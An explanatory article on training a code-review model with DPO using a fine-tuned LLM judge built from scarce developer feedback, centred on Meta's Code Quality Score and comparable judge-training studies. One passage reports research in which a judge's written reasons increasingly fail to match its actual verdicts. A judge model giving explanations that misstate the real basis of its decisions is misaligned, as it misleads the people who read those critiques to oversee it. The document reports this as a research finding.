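# Training a language model on scarce developer feedback through a fine-tuned LLM judge and DPO

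## What is the method, and when is it needed?

Laboratories train language models in stages. A long first stage on raw text produces a model that can continue any passage. Several shorter stages, called post-training, then teach it to answer questions or do a job. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it learns from tasks where a program can check the result, such as code that comes with tests.

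Much useful work in software has no such check. Whether a code review comment is worth a colleague's time is a matter of opinion, and the developers' opinion is the one that counts. Preference tuning suits this kind of work, but it needs many judgements. A team that has put a model in front of its developers may have only a thousand or two reactions, made up of thumbs up or down and some written complaints. The team can work around this shortage by fine-tuning a second language model, the judge, on those reactions. The judge scores many new outputs from the first model, usually called the policy. The team then uses the scores to build comparisons between outputs and trains the policy on them with direct preference optimization (DPO).

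### Too few reactions, and hardly any comparisons

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. People who use DPO generally have thousands of pairs. The three public datasets in *Preference Packing* (2026), a study of training efficiency, hold about 5,700, 7,560 and 12,700. Using more may add little. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports DPO scores of 80.6, 80.9 and 80.3 on the same test with 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs. With far fewer pairs, DPO seems to have little effect. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), training on 65 to 325 pairs for writing sonnets raised a small model's score, already above 41, by at most 0.28 points over SFT alone.

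None of these works measured the minimum number of pairs needed, and the gap between 325 and 5,000 is wide. A larger model might also learn more from a few hundred pairs than the sonnet writer did. "Thousands" is therefore a fair working figure, but it is based more on common practice than on measurement.

Developers rarely click feedback buttons, so it is hard to collect thousands of ratings this way. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant inside their editor. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At that rate, collecting 1,500 ratings would take around a quarter of a million turns. Feedback is also scarce from other users. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), readers voted on 690 of 27,587 review comments about research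 papers (2.5%). *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with general AI assistants.

Paying experts to judge instead is expensive. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi et al., 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge.

There is a second difficulty, which more clicks would not cure. A thumb attaches to one output. DPO needs a verdict between two outputs for the same input, and stray thumbs will rarely fall on both. Asking for the comparison outright did not work well either for Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Code Quality Score*, who built a code review system at Meta. Their developers were less willing to compare two reviews of the same change than to criticise one. (Presumably a critique of a review of your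 own code feels like part of the job, and reading a rival review of it does not.)

### The chain, as Meta built it

Meta's Code Quality Score reviews diffs, which are sets of code changes shown as added and removed lines. It relies mainly on two fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The policy, called the "issue collector", lists issues in a diff, each with a tag such as "DedupeLogic" (duplicated logic), a location in the code and an explanation. The "issue validator" contains the judge, which scores each issue from 0 to 10. These scores and a set of hand-written rules determine which issues the engineer who wrote the diff sees. The same judge had earlier supplied the scores for the policy's DPO training. Wong and colleagues deployed the system to more than 5,000 engineers.

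The team gives several reasons for training its own judge. The licences of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude barred them from using those models' verdicts as a training signal. They could have used off-the-shelf open models, but these judged worse than the one they trained. They also thought they had too little data to train a conventional reward model. A team with different licences or a better open model might not need the method.

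The method has five steps: collect developer feedback, fine-tune a judge on it, score the policy's outputs with the judge, build preference pairs from the scores, and train the policy on those pairs with DPO. At Meta, beta testers reacted to the policy's reviews of about 1,500 diffs, which after cleaning gave some 1,600 critiques, short written assessments of single issues. The team fine-tuned the judge on these critiques, used it to score issues that the policy had generated for 5,000 diffs, and built about 8,400 preference pairs from the scores. This is about five times as many training examples, but it includes no new developer opinions. Whatever the pairs contain beyond the critiques came from what Llama had already learned elsewhere, or is noise. Wong and colleagues write that their judge "was able to effectively transfer limited developer feedback into preference signals", but how far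 that is true depends on what gets lost or added at each step.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads one or more outputs and returns a verdict, score or comparison. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where the judge $J$ maps candidates $C_1, \dots, C_n$ to a result $R$. Judgement is pointwise with one candidate and pairwise with two. The result can be a score, a ranking or a selection. Meta's judge is pointwise and returns scores, which suits developers who will only assess one output at a time.

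A scalar reward model does a similar job but is built differently. In the usual construction, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), engineers add a layer on top of a language model that outputs a single number. They then train the model on human comparisons so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. The judges in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) generate a written critique along with their decision, whereas the reward models there output only the number.

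This difference may explain why Wong and colleagues thought 1,600 critiques were enough to train a judge but too few for a reward model. The reward model's added layer has to learn its scale from comparisons, and they had none. A judge trains on sentences, which a language model already handles, and a sentence like "this function already has a docstring" gives more information than a thumbs down. They cite earlier work in which judges that write a critique before scoring often needed less data. Their view is reasonable, but they did not test it at Meta by training a reward model.

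### What DPO does with a pair

Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, then have the policy generate outputs and adjust it to raise their reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the last two steps collapse into one loss computed directly on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

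Here $x$ is the input (a diff, at Meta), $y_w$ is the chosen output and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to output $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO, which at Meta was the policy after SFT. The log ratio $\rho(y)$ is positive if training has made $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model, and Meta used 0.1.

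The formula comes out of two assumptions. One is the goal that RLHF already had, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution,

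$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output and far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.

The other assumption is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which $y_w$ beats $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both outputs answer the same input, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels in the subtraction. The probability of the observed preference can then be written using only the policy and the reference model. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so training needs no separate reward model.

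DPO doesn't need a separate model of people's preferences if people supply the comparisons, but the method described here uses one as the judge. It still keeps DPO's practical advantage, because the judge does all its scoring once, before DPO starts, and training needs no new outputs.

In one pair, the chosen output points out that two files in a diff duplicate the same logic, while the rejected output for that diff proposes a shared function for a trivial three-line fetch. The probability of a whole output is tiny, so logarithms are easier to work with. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen output a log probability of −42 and the rejected one −40 (both numbers are invented). The rejected output is then about seven times as likely as the chosen one.

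At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are 0, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. The gradient step raises the log probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, each with weight $\beta \times 0.5 = 0.05$. Suppose that after many steps the chosen output has a log probability of −39 and the rejected one −47. The log ratios are then +3 and −7, the margin is $0.1 \times (3 + 7) = 1$, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. The chosen output is about 3,000 times as likely as the rejected one. The weight on this pair has dropped to $0.1 \times \sigma(-1) \approx 0.027$, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log ratios would need to be only 2 apart instead of 10 to reach the same loss, so a larger $\beta$ lets the policy stay closer to the reference model.

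The same arithmetic applies when the judge labels a pair the wrong way round. If it had marked the trivial comment as chosen, the margin at this point would be −1 and the weight 0.073, nearly three times as large, and the update would push the policy back towards the bad comment.

The DPO loss doesn't include the judge's scores, so it treats a pair scored 9 against 2 the same way as a pair scored 6 against 5. *DPO-F+* (2025) tries to address this limitation for feedback on code repairs. With plain DPO, the team can use the size of the score gap only when choosing which pairs to keep.

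Lowering the loss also doesn't guarantee that chosen outputs become more likely. If the chosen output's log probability is −45 and the rejected one's is −53, the log ratios are −3 and −13. They still differ by 10 and the loss is still 0.31, but the policy now gives the good comment a twentieth of its original probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and found it even when training on a single pair of one-word answers. Teaching a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect grows as the two outputs become more alike in the model's internal representation, and dropping the most similar pairs largely prevented the damage in their tests. *Understanding the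 Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also treats a fall in both likelihoods as common.

### Two meanings of "small"

Papers on this subject use "small" to describe either the training set or the judge. Meta's training set was small, with about 1,600 critiques, but its judge had 70 billion parameters. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) fine-tuned judges of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters to decide whether a piece of code is correct, using 19,484 training samples. They could collect so many because running the tests labelled each sample automatically.

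Saving on labels and saving on the model suit different teams. Crupi and colleagues estimate that a 4-billion-parameter model runs on a graphics card that costs about $300, while a Llama model the size of Meta's judge needs about $50,000 of hardware. But no test suite can label a remark about readability, so a team in Meta's position has to work with few labels and pay for a larger model.

Small judges with no special training do poorly on code, according to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025). After fine-tuning, Crupi and colleagues' small models agreed with test results about as well as GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that was not fine-tuned. But those models had plenty of data and only had to answer a yes-or-no question. *SLMJury* (2026) compared sixteen judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the best at yes-or-no verdicts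 ranked only ninth at scoring open-ended conversation. Scoring review comments from 0 to 10 is closer to the second task, so the success of small judges on test-labelled code is weak evidence of how one would do with 1,600 developer critiques.

### Where the method comes from

Lambert traces learning from comparisons through three stages: work up to 2018 on reinforcement learning from preferences, often in control problems; its application to language models from 2019; and its spread after ChatGPT. People supplied the labels in this work. Researchers then began to have a language model make the comparisons, which *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People still guided the labels by writing principles for what the model should prefer. *FairJudge* (2026) places DPO, large AI-labelled datasets such as UltraFeedback, and benchmarks for the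 judges themselves in the same lineage.

Researchers next began training judges. *CritiqueLLM* (2023), whose method Meta followed, fine-tuned a model to write informative critiques by training it on critiques from prompted language models. Wong and colleagues instead used critiques from their own developers, so that the judge would learn what those developers object to. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) has a related aim but uses a lighter technique, soft prompt tuning, which leaves the judge's weights unchanged and learns a short sequence of numerical vectors to place before its input.

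## How do developers' reactions become a trained judge?

Developers can react to a model's output by clicking thumbs up or down, writing a critique, editing the output or choosing between two versions of it. Each type of reaction takes a different amount of effort and gives the team different information. The choice of type matters most when reactions are few, because a judge can only learn preferences that the developers expressed.

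### What each reaction costs, and what it reveals

| Reaction | What the developer does | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Reads one output and clicks | Whether this person accepted it |
| Critique | Reads one output and writes a sentence or two | Why it was good or bad, if the text is specific |
| Edit | Repairs the output or writes a replacement | What a better output looks like |
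| Comparison | Reads two outputs for the same input and picks one | Which of the two is better |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the easiest of these to collect and carries the least information. It also depends on both the quality of the output and how strict the developer is. Two developers may agree that a remark about a missing docstring is correct but minor, and still click differently because only one of them minds minor remarks. What a judge learns from many people's thumbs therefore depends partly on who happened to click.

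A comparison removes much of this noise because one person applies the same standard to both outputs. It is also the format DPO requires. But the developer has to read twice as much and still gives only a single choice, without a reason.

Wong and colleagues describe a review comment that wrongly warned of a memory leak in C++ code that used "placement new", which builds an object in memory the program already holds. A thumbs down marks the comment as wrong, but a critique that mentions placement new also explains why, and a judge could apply that explanation to other code.

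When a developer edits an output, the improved version and the original form a preference pair. Editing takes effort, but developers who need the output would do it even if nobody collected the result. Merging a suggestion or leaving generated code in place for months is also something they would do anyway. However, the team usually doesn't know why a developer made an edit. For example, a developer may rewrite a correct comment only because of its tone.

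This ranking by effort is based more on common sense than on measurement. Wong and colleagues do report that Meta's developers would rather criticise one review than compare two, but they say this from experience and give no response rates for either task.

### Choosing between drafts while grading

People do compare outputs when it saves them work. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (2025), Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech collected comparisons from teaching assistants (TAs) who had to comment on students' homework in a Stanford probability course. For each student answer, the TA saw two draft comments, one from GPT-4o, a commercial model, and one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the team was training. The TA could send a draft as it was, edit it or write a new comment.

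The team turned each of these actions into preference pairs. When the assistant sent a draft unchanged, that draft became the chosen output and the other became the rejected one. An edited or new comment gave two pairs, because the human text counted as better than both drafts. This produced an average of 1,408 preference pairs per assignment. The course had about 300 students and each assignment had two to four problems, so the pairs probably came from around 900 student answers. A single assistant graded each problem, so the pairs from each assignment reflected the preferences of only two to four people.

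After each assignment, Woodrow and colleagues trained the Llama model on the pairs with DPO, without a judge, and used the new version to draft comments for the next assignment. Ten current or former members of the course staff later compared comments without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the DPO model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time. For insight, they rated the DPO model 3.13 out of 5 and the version from before DPO 2.82.

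A small model can therefore improve through DPO on human preferences alone, with roughly as many examples per round as Meta had critiques. The version the staff tested came after three rounds, so it may have learned from around 4,200 pairs. The assistants also wrote their own comments for 49% to 71% of the answers, depending on the assignment. Each of these comments gave two pairs, so human writing was the chosen output in roughly two thirds to five sixths of the training pairs. This means the model learned at least as much from examples of good comments as from choices between drafts.

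The assistants had a reason to read both drafts because a usable one would save them from writing a comment, whereas Meta's beta testers had little to gain from reading a second review. The closest equivalent in software would be an engineer who has to review a colleague's diff and can choose between two drafted comments. A team whose tool can offer reviewers this choice may be able to collect comparisons.

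### From a beta test to 1,600 examples

Meta's team first needed a reviewer good enough to show to people. They gathered about 6,000 diffs from the previous two years with review comments from colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct sorted the comments into good and bad and rewrote the good ones as explanations of an issue. It discarded comments that were nitpicks, gave the author nothing to act on, or depended on something outside the diff. The team then fine-tuned a copy of Llama on the remaining 5,000 diffs.

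The team then beta-tested this SFT reviewer with a group of developers, asking them for a thumbs up or down and a written critique on every issue it raised. The team collected these reactions for about 1,500 diffs. The judge would later score new issues from this same reviewer, so the testers were reacting to the kinds of mistakes the judge would have to recognise.

Not every critique was useful. Wong and colleagues therefore passed each reaction to Llama, together with the diff, the issue and the thumb. Their prompt asked for two things:

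- **A grade from 0 to 5 for the developer's text.** Good feedback was supposed to point out specifically what was wrong with the review, and 0 meant that Llama had not understood the feedback at all.
- **A one-sentence critique.** Llama had to rewrite the developer's text using its own knowledge of software engineering. If the text was poor or missing, it had to write a critique itself, based only on whether the thumb was up or down.

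The team dropped the feedback with low grades and kept about 1,600 examples. As a rough estimate, the filter may have removed between a quarter and a third of the feedback that wasn't set aside for testing. This assumes that the SFT reviewer raised issues at the same rate in the beta test as on a separate benchmark, where it raised 130 issues on about 80 diffs, or 1.6 per diff. At that rate, the beta test would have produced about 2,400 reactions. The share removed could be much higher if the reviewer raised more issues per diff in the beta test.

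After this step, only the thumbs-up or thumbs-down is certain to come from a developer. Llama processed every critique, so the judge's training text may contain no sentence exactly as a developer wrote it. This does little harm when the developer gave a clear reason and Llama only tidied the wording, but it matters more when Llama had to supply the reason.

Suppose a tester had clicked thumbs down on the false memory-leak warning and written only "no". Llama might correctly explain that placement new allocates no memory. It might instead write that the warning is too minor to mention, which is plausible but not what the tester meant. Both explanations fit the thumbs down, so nothing in the process would catch the error. The reviewer that raised the false alarm was a fine-tuned Llama, so the original model could easily make the same mistake.

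The filter should have removed some of these invented reasons, because an empty or vague comment should get a low grade. Depending on how strict the cut-off was, it could have removed nearly all of them or let many through. Wong and colleagues report neither the cut-off nor the number of critiques that Llama wrote from only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The 1,600 examples therefore contain about 1,600 developer verdicts, but we don't know how many also contain the developer's reasons.

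The grading rule may also have favoured complaints. A tester who agrees with an issue has no problem to point out, so a comment like "good catch" would probably get a low grade. If so, the filter removed more approval than criticism, and the judge was trained on a harsher set of opinions than the testers had expressed. The team does not report the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down in the training set, which would show whether this happened.

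### The training run

The team trained the judge by supervised fine-tuning, starting again from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The input was a diff with the reviewer's output, and the target was the curated critique, apparently with the developer's verdict.

They used a batch size of 32, so the model processed 32 examples before each adjustment of its weights (a step). The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was $2 \times 10^{-7}$. With 1,600 examples, one pass through the data (an epoch) took 50 steps. The judge was most accurate at the fourth epoch, after about 200 steps. The SFT reviewer, which had more than three times as many examples, started to get worse after one epoch.

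Meta's judge trained for two hundred steps at a low learning rate, which probably left it close to the Llama it started from. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a judge with a peak learning rate 45 times as high, although their model was a tenth of the size and smaller models usually tolerate higher rates. On held-out reviews, Meta's judge agreed with developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions 62% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama before this training.

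Testers only clicked thumbs up or down, so the meaning of the judge's 0-to-10 scores comes from the scoring prompt. The prompt reserves 8 to 10 for major bugs and security concerns and gives 3 to 7 to correct suggestions about style, readability and similar matters, which Meta mainly built the system to find. A tester who was delighted by a better function name could only click thumbs up, and under the prompt's rules that suggestion should not get more than a 7. Whether it gets a 4 or a 6 depends on what Llama had already learned and whatever the critiques changed.

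### Why the judge learns to write critiques

Wong and colleagues followed the method of *CritiqueLLM*. In their summary of that work, even models like GPT-4 wrote critiques too uninformative for grading answers finely, and fine-tuning on a small set of good critiques led to more precise scores. They also cite Ankner and colleagues, who in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) trained a model to write a free-form critique and then turn it into a preference score. Writing the critique made the model better at picking the preferred of two answers.

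Having the judge write an explanation before its score might work for two reasons. First, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so a judge that has just written "this variable is never used as a divisor" is unlikely to give a high score to a warning about division by zero. Second, a written sentence gives the model more to learn from than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

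Meta's judge could benefit only partly from the first effect. In the output format the team used for scoring, the judge marks an issue as valid or invalid, then gives the score, and then explains it. The explanation comes too late to influence the score, so the critiques could help at this point only through the changed weights. Putting the explanation first would be an easy change to test.

Ye and colleagues tested whether written reasons help by training judges with and without them. Both kinds of judge did about equally well on ordinary test questions. The researchers suggest that the answers already included their reasoning, so the judge could add little by reasoning again.

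Writing reasons helped the judge when the training data contained a misleading pattern. In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite good answers in a casual style and bad answers in a formal one, then reversed the styles in the test. The judge that wrote reasons did significantly better once this pattern affected more than a fifth of the training data. When they made the good answers longer instead, the difference appeared at about a third. A small set of reactions from one group of testers may well contain patterns like these, so protecting against them could matter more to Meta than a slightly higher average.

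However, a critique isn't always the real basis for the verdict. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate their judge's reasons at several points in training. The reasons became more correct but matched the judge's own verdicts less and less. In one example, the judge chose the right answer to an arithmetic problem, but its explanation discussed how the two answers were presented and missed a miscalculation in the other one. The researchers suspect this happens because the labels cover only the verdict. A team that reads its judge's critiques to learn why an output scored highly could be misled.

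### Contrast instead of imitation

Meta's team trained its judge to imitate critiques, so it needed good ones and used Llama to produce them. Other researchers let the judge write its own critiques and use the human label only to check its final verdict.

Ye and colleagues call their version of this Con-J. They start with comparisons that people have labelled. For each one, the untrained judge writes eight judgements, each with a reason and a verdict. Judgements with the right verdict become chosen outputs and those with the wrong verdict become rejected ones, which gives up to four pairs. Because all eight verdicts may agree, leaving nothing to pair, the researchers also prompt the model twice with a hint. They tell it once that the right answer is better and once that the wrong answer is better, and ask it to justify the choice each time. They then train the judge on all the pairs with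 DPO.

Con-J raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 53.6% to 72.4% on creative writing, from 63.4% to 85.0% on mathematics and from 61.7% to 70.1% on code. When the researchers trained the same model only to imitate the correct judgements, it reached just 54.6%, 64.2% and 63.5%. They suggest that a model trained this way can learn the phrasing of judgements without learning when each is true, because opposite judgements such as "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" and "answer 2 has logical errors, so answer 1 is better" consist of almost the same words. DPO shows the model a right and a wrong judgement of the same case, so it learns from the difference between them.

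This result is a reason for caution about training a judge by imitation, as Meta did. But Con-J used about 120,000 human comparisons for writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. An ordinary reward model trained on the same labels came close, with 69.4%, 84.8% and 69.4%. These results don't show whether contrast would beat imitation with 1,600 examples.

The method would be easy to adapt to thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions. A team could sample several critiques of each issue and treat those that agree with the developer's reaction as chosen and the others as rejected. The team would no longer need a rewritten critique for every reaction, but it would lose the developers' written reasons unless it gave them to the model as hints.

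Seraj, Mohajeri and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Alignment with Less*, take a similar approach with a data set nearly as small as Meta's. They wanted a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to score answers as one particular judge would. They had 2,000 answers to reasoning problems and about 2,400 answers to questions that test truthfulness, each with that judge's score and written feedback.

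Their baseline used the reference judge's feedback as the chosen output and Llama's own as the rejected one. In the augmented version, Llama received the reference feedback as a hint and generated many assessments at different temperatures (settings that control how varied the output is). Assessments that matched the reference score became chosen outputs, and the rest became rejected ones. This produced 4,900 and 6,700 examples from the two sets.

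The researchers measured success by the correlation between Llama's scores and the reference scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On reasoning problems, the correlation was 0.31 before training, 0.54 with the baseline and 0.63 with the augmented data. On truthfulness questions, the corresponding figures were 0.29, 0.36 and 0.43. For building preference pairs, however, the ranking of answers matters more than their exact scores. On a measure of ranking alone, the augmented judge did slightly worse than the baseline on truthfulness questions, at 0.34 against 0.36. High scores were far more common than low ones in the truthfulness data, and augmentation made this imbalance worse. Picking a smaller set with a better balance of scores raised the ranking measure to 0.40.

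These are large gains from about 2,000 labels, but the reference judge was GPT-4. Its judgments are presumably more consistent than those of a group of developers with different tastes, and it writes feedback for every answer. The same method would probably gain less from human reactions.

### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

More recent judges learn by trial and error. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the judge writes a group of judgements on the same case. Each gets a reward $R_i$, which in the simplest form is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. Training then makes each judgement more or less likely according to its advantage,

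$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation.

The same method could be applied to thumbs. For example, if a developer gives an issue a thumbs down and the judge writes 16 critiques of it, four of which call the issue invalid, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The four correct critiques get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58, so training strongly favours the correct ones. If all 16 give the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the label, so easy cases and cases the judge always gets wrong add little to training.

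In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge this way to compare two answers to a reasoning problem. They used about 10,000 pairs of answers and no human preferences, because they could label each answer by checking its final result. Such judges often change their verdict when the answers swap places, so they had the judge assess each pair 16 times in each order and calculated the advantage both within each order and across the two.

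On JudgeBench, a test in which a judge must choose correctly with the answers in both orders, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 56.9%. Ordinary GRPO with the same data reached 52.0%. Imitation and DPO, which both trained the judge on judgements written by a larger Llama model, lowered accuracy to 42.9% and 46.6%. Xu and colleagues suspect this was partly because the training text was unlike the judge's own.

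If they are right, Meta's rewriting step had an advantage as well as a drawback. The same Llama model wrote the judge's training sentences and later learned from them, so the wording would have been close to its usual output. This may have made imitation safer at Meta than in the *J4R* experiments, but nobody has tested that.

*FairJudge* (2026) combines all three techniques. Its judge first learns by imitation to follow a written list of criteria. DPO then trains it to ignore features such as length and the order of the answers. Finally, GRPO rewards it for giving consistent verdicts whether it scores answers one at a time or compares them. The training data came from existing evaluation records and a stronger teacher model, apparently without new human labels. On one test, an 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with human annotators rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. No single technique accounts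 for the gain, since leaving out any one stage lowered the score by 1.1 to 2.8 points.

Even after training for consistency, the *FairJudge* model's separate scores agreed with its own direct comparisons in only 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6%. In the other cases, roughly a third, a team that turned single scores into comparisons would get a different preference than if it had asked the judge to compare directly.

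The table sets these judges side by side, from the fewest labels to the most.

| Judge | Labels | Source of the labels | Parameters | Result before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | About 1,600 critiques | Developers, with rewriting by Llama | 70 billion | 56% to 62% agreement with thumbs |
| Seraj and colleagues | 2,000 and 2,400 scores with feedback | GPT-4 | 8 billion | Correlation 0.31 to 0.63 and 0.29 to 0.43 |
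| Xu and colleagues | About 10,000 pairs | Checks of the final answer | 7 billion | 49.1% to 56.9% on JudgeBench |
| *FairJudge* | About 16,000 examples | Existing records and a teacher model | 8 billion | 69.6% to 76.8% agreement with annotators |
| Ye and colleagues | 120,000, 50,000 and 50,000 comparisons | Human annotators | 7 billion | 53.6% to 72.4%, 63.4% to 85.0% and 61.7% to 70.1% |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods by their gains. Of these judges, only Meta's had to learn human opinions from few labels. The others had many more labels, or labels that came from a model or an answer key. The newer methods look promising for a team that, like Meta's, has few human labels, but the evidence comes from easier conditions.

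### How large does the judge have to be?

When labels are few, most of the judge's ability has to come from its base model, which is an argument for starting with a large one. Meta's judge had 70 billion parameters, but Meta did not report training a smaller one on the same critiques, so its results don't show whether that size was necessary.

None of the other four works settles this either, because none varies the judge's size while holding human labels at one or two thousand. *FairJudge* comes closest, with three judge sizes and the same kind of training data. Agreement with human annotators was 71.5% at 2 billion parameters, 69.3% at 4 billion and 76.8% at 8 billion. On its two other test sets, agreement rose with each increase in size.

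The choice of starting model can matter as much as size. Xu and colleagues applied the same training to two 7-billion-parameter models, a general assistant and CompassJudger, which other researchers had already trained as a judge. After training, the general assistant averaged 46.0% on reasoning tests and CompassJudger averaged 50.4%. A team with few labels could also start with a public judge and use its own reactions only to adjust it. But the extra training can make such a judge worse at what it already does well. CompassJudger's accuracy on a test of helpful and harmless answers fell from 83.3% to 77.8% after its training on reasoning problems.

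Taking a majority vote over repeated assessments can make up for some of a small judge's weakness. When Xu and colleagues had their judge assess each JudgeBench case 30 times and took the majority verdict, it reached 64.9%. A judge with 32 billion parameters reached 54.3% using about the same amount of computation for a single long answer. The method described here leaves time for repeated assessments because nobody is waiting for the judge's scores. But voting only cancels errors that vary between attempts, so it won't correct a judge that has learned the wrong idea of what developers dislike about docstring comments.

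## How well does such a judge agree with developers?

Wong and colleagues tested Meta's trained judge on 200 code reviews, 100 that beta testers had given a thumbs up and 100 that they had given a thumbs down. The trained judge agreed with the developers on 124 reviews (62%), and the untrained Llama agreed on 112 (56%). Tossing a coin would give about 100 matches.

The even split makes the figures easier to interpret. Developers who used the finished system clicked thumbs up about 60% of the time, so a judge that approved everything would agree with about 60% of their ratings. On the balanced test, that judge would score 50%.

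A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the judge makes more mistakes on good reviews or bad ones. Given 100 of each, a judge could reach 62% accuracy by classifying 62 of each correctly, or by approving 90 of the good reviews and rejecting only 34 of the bad ones. Wong and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for good and bad reviews.

### What 200 reviews can establish

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 200 reviews, the interval is about 55 to 69% for the trained judge and 49 to 63% for the untrained model. The trained judge is very probably better than chance, but it might not be better than the untrained model. If each model had judged a separate set of 200 reviews, the interval for the six-point difference would run from about −4 to +16 points.

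Both models judged the same reviews, so a paired comparison could settle more. It ignores the reviews that both models got right or both got wrong, and counts only those where exactly one was right. Suppose the trained judge alone was right $b$ times and the untrained model alone $c$ times. We know that $b - c = 12$, but the strength of the evidence depends on $b + c$:

- If the models differed on only 12 reviews and the trained judge was right every time, luck would produce a result this lopsided about once in 2,000 tries.
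- If they differed on 40 reviews, split 26 to 14, luck would do so about 8% of the time.

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if $b + c$ is 30 or less. Wong and colleagues report neither $b$ nor $c$, so the gain from training is plausible but not established.

The 62% may also be slightly too high. The team presumably kept the 200 reviews out of the judge's training data, but they don't say so. They also chose the fourth pass through the data because the judge was most accurate there, but they don't say which examples they used to measure this. If they used the same 200, some of the gain could come from choosing the version that happened to score best on them.

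### Training made the judge stricter

Wong and colleagues call the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings noisy, and they ran a second check. In a sample of 1,000 issues, they looked for those that one model marked as invalid (a score of −1) and the other scored positively. They found 38, and the trained judge was the one that rejected the issue in 35 of them. If both models were equally likely to be the one rejecting, a split this uneven would almost never occur, so training made the judge stricter.

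A stricter judge is better only if its extra rejections are correct. The team read the 38 cases and concluded that the trained judge was closer to what developers felt. They don't report how many of the 35 rejected issues had received a thumbs down, or whether the people reading the cases knew which model had given each verdict.

This check's result is also hard to reconcile with the first one's. Getting 12 more of 200 reviews right requires different verdicts on at least 12 of them, or 6%. In the second check, the models differed on only 3.8% of issues, which would be seven or eight in 200.

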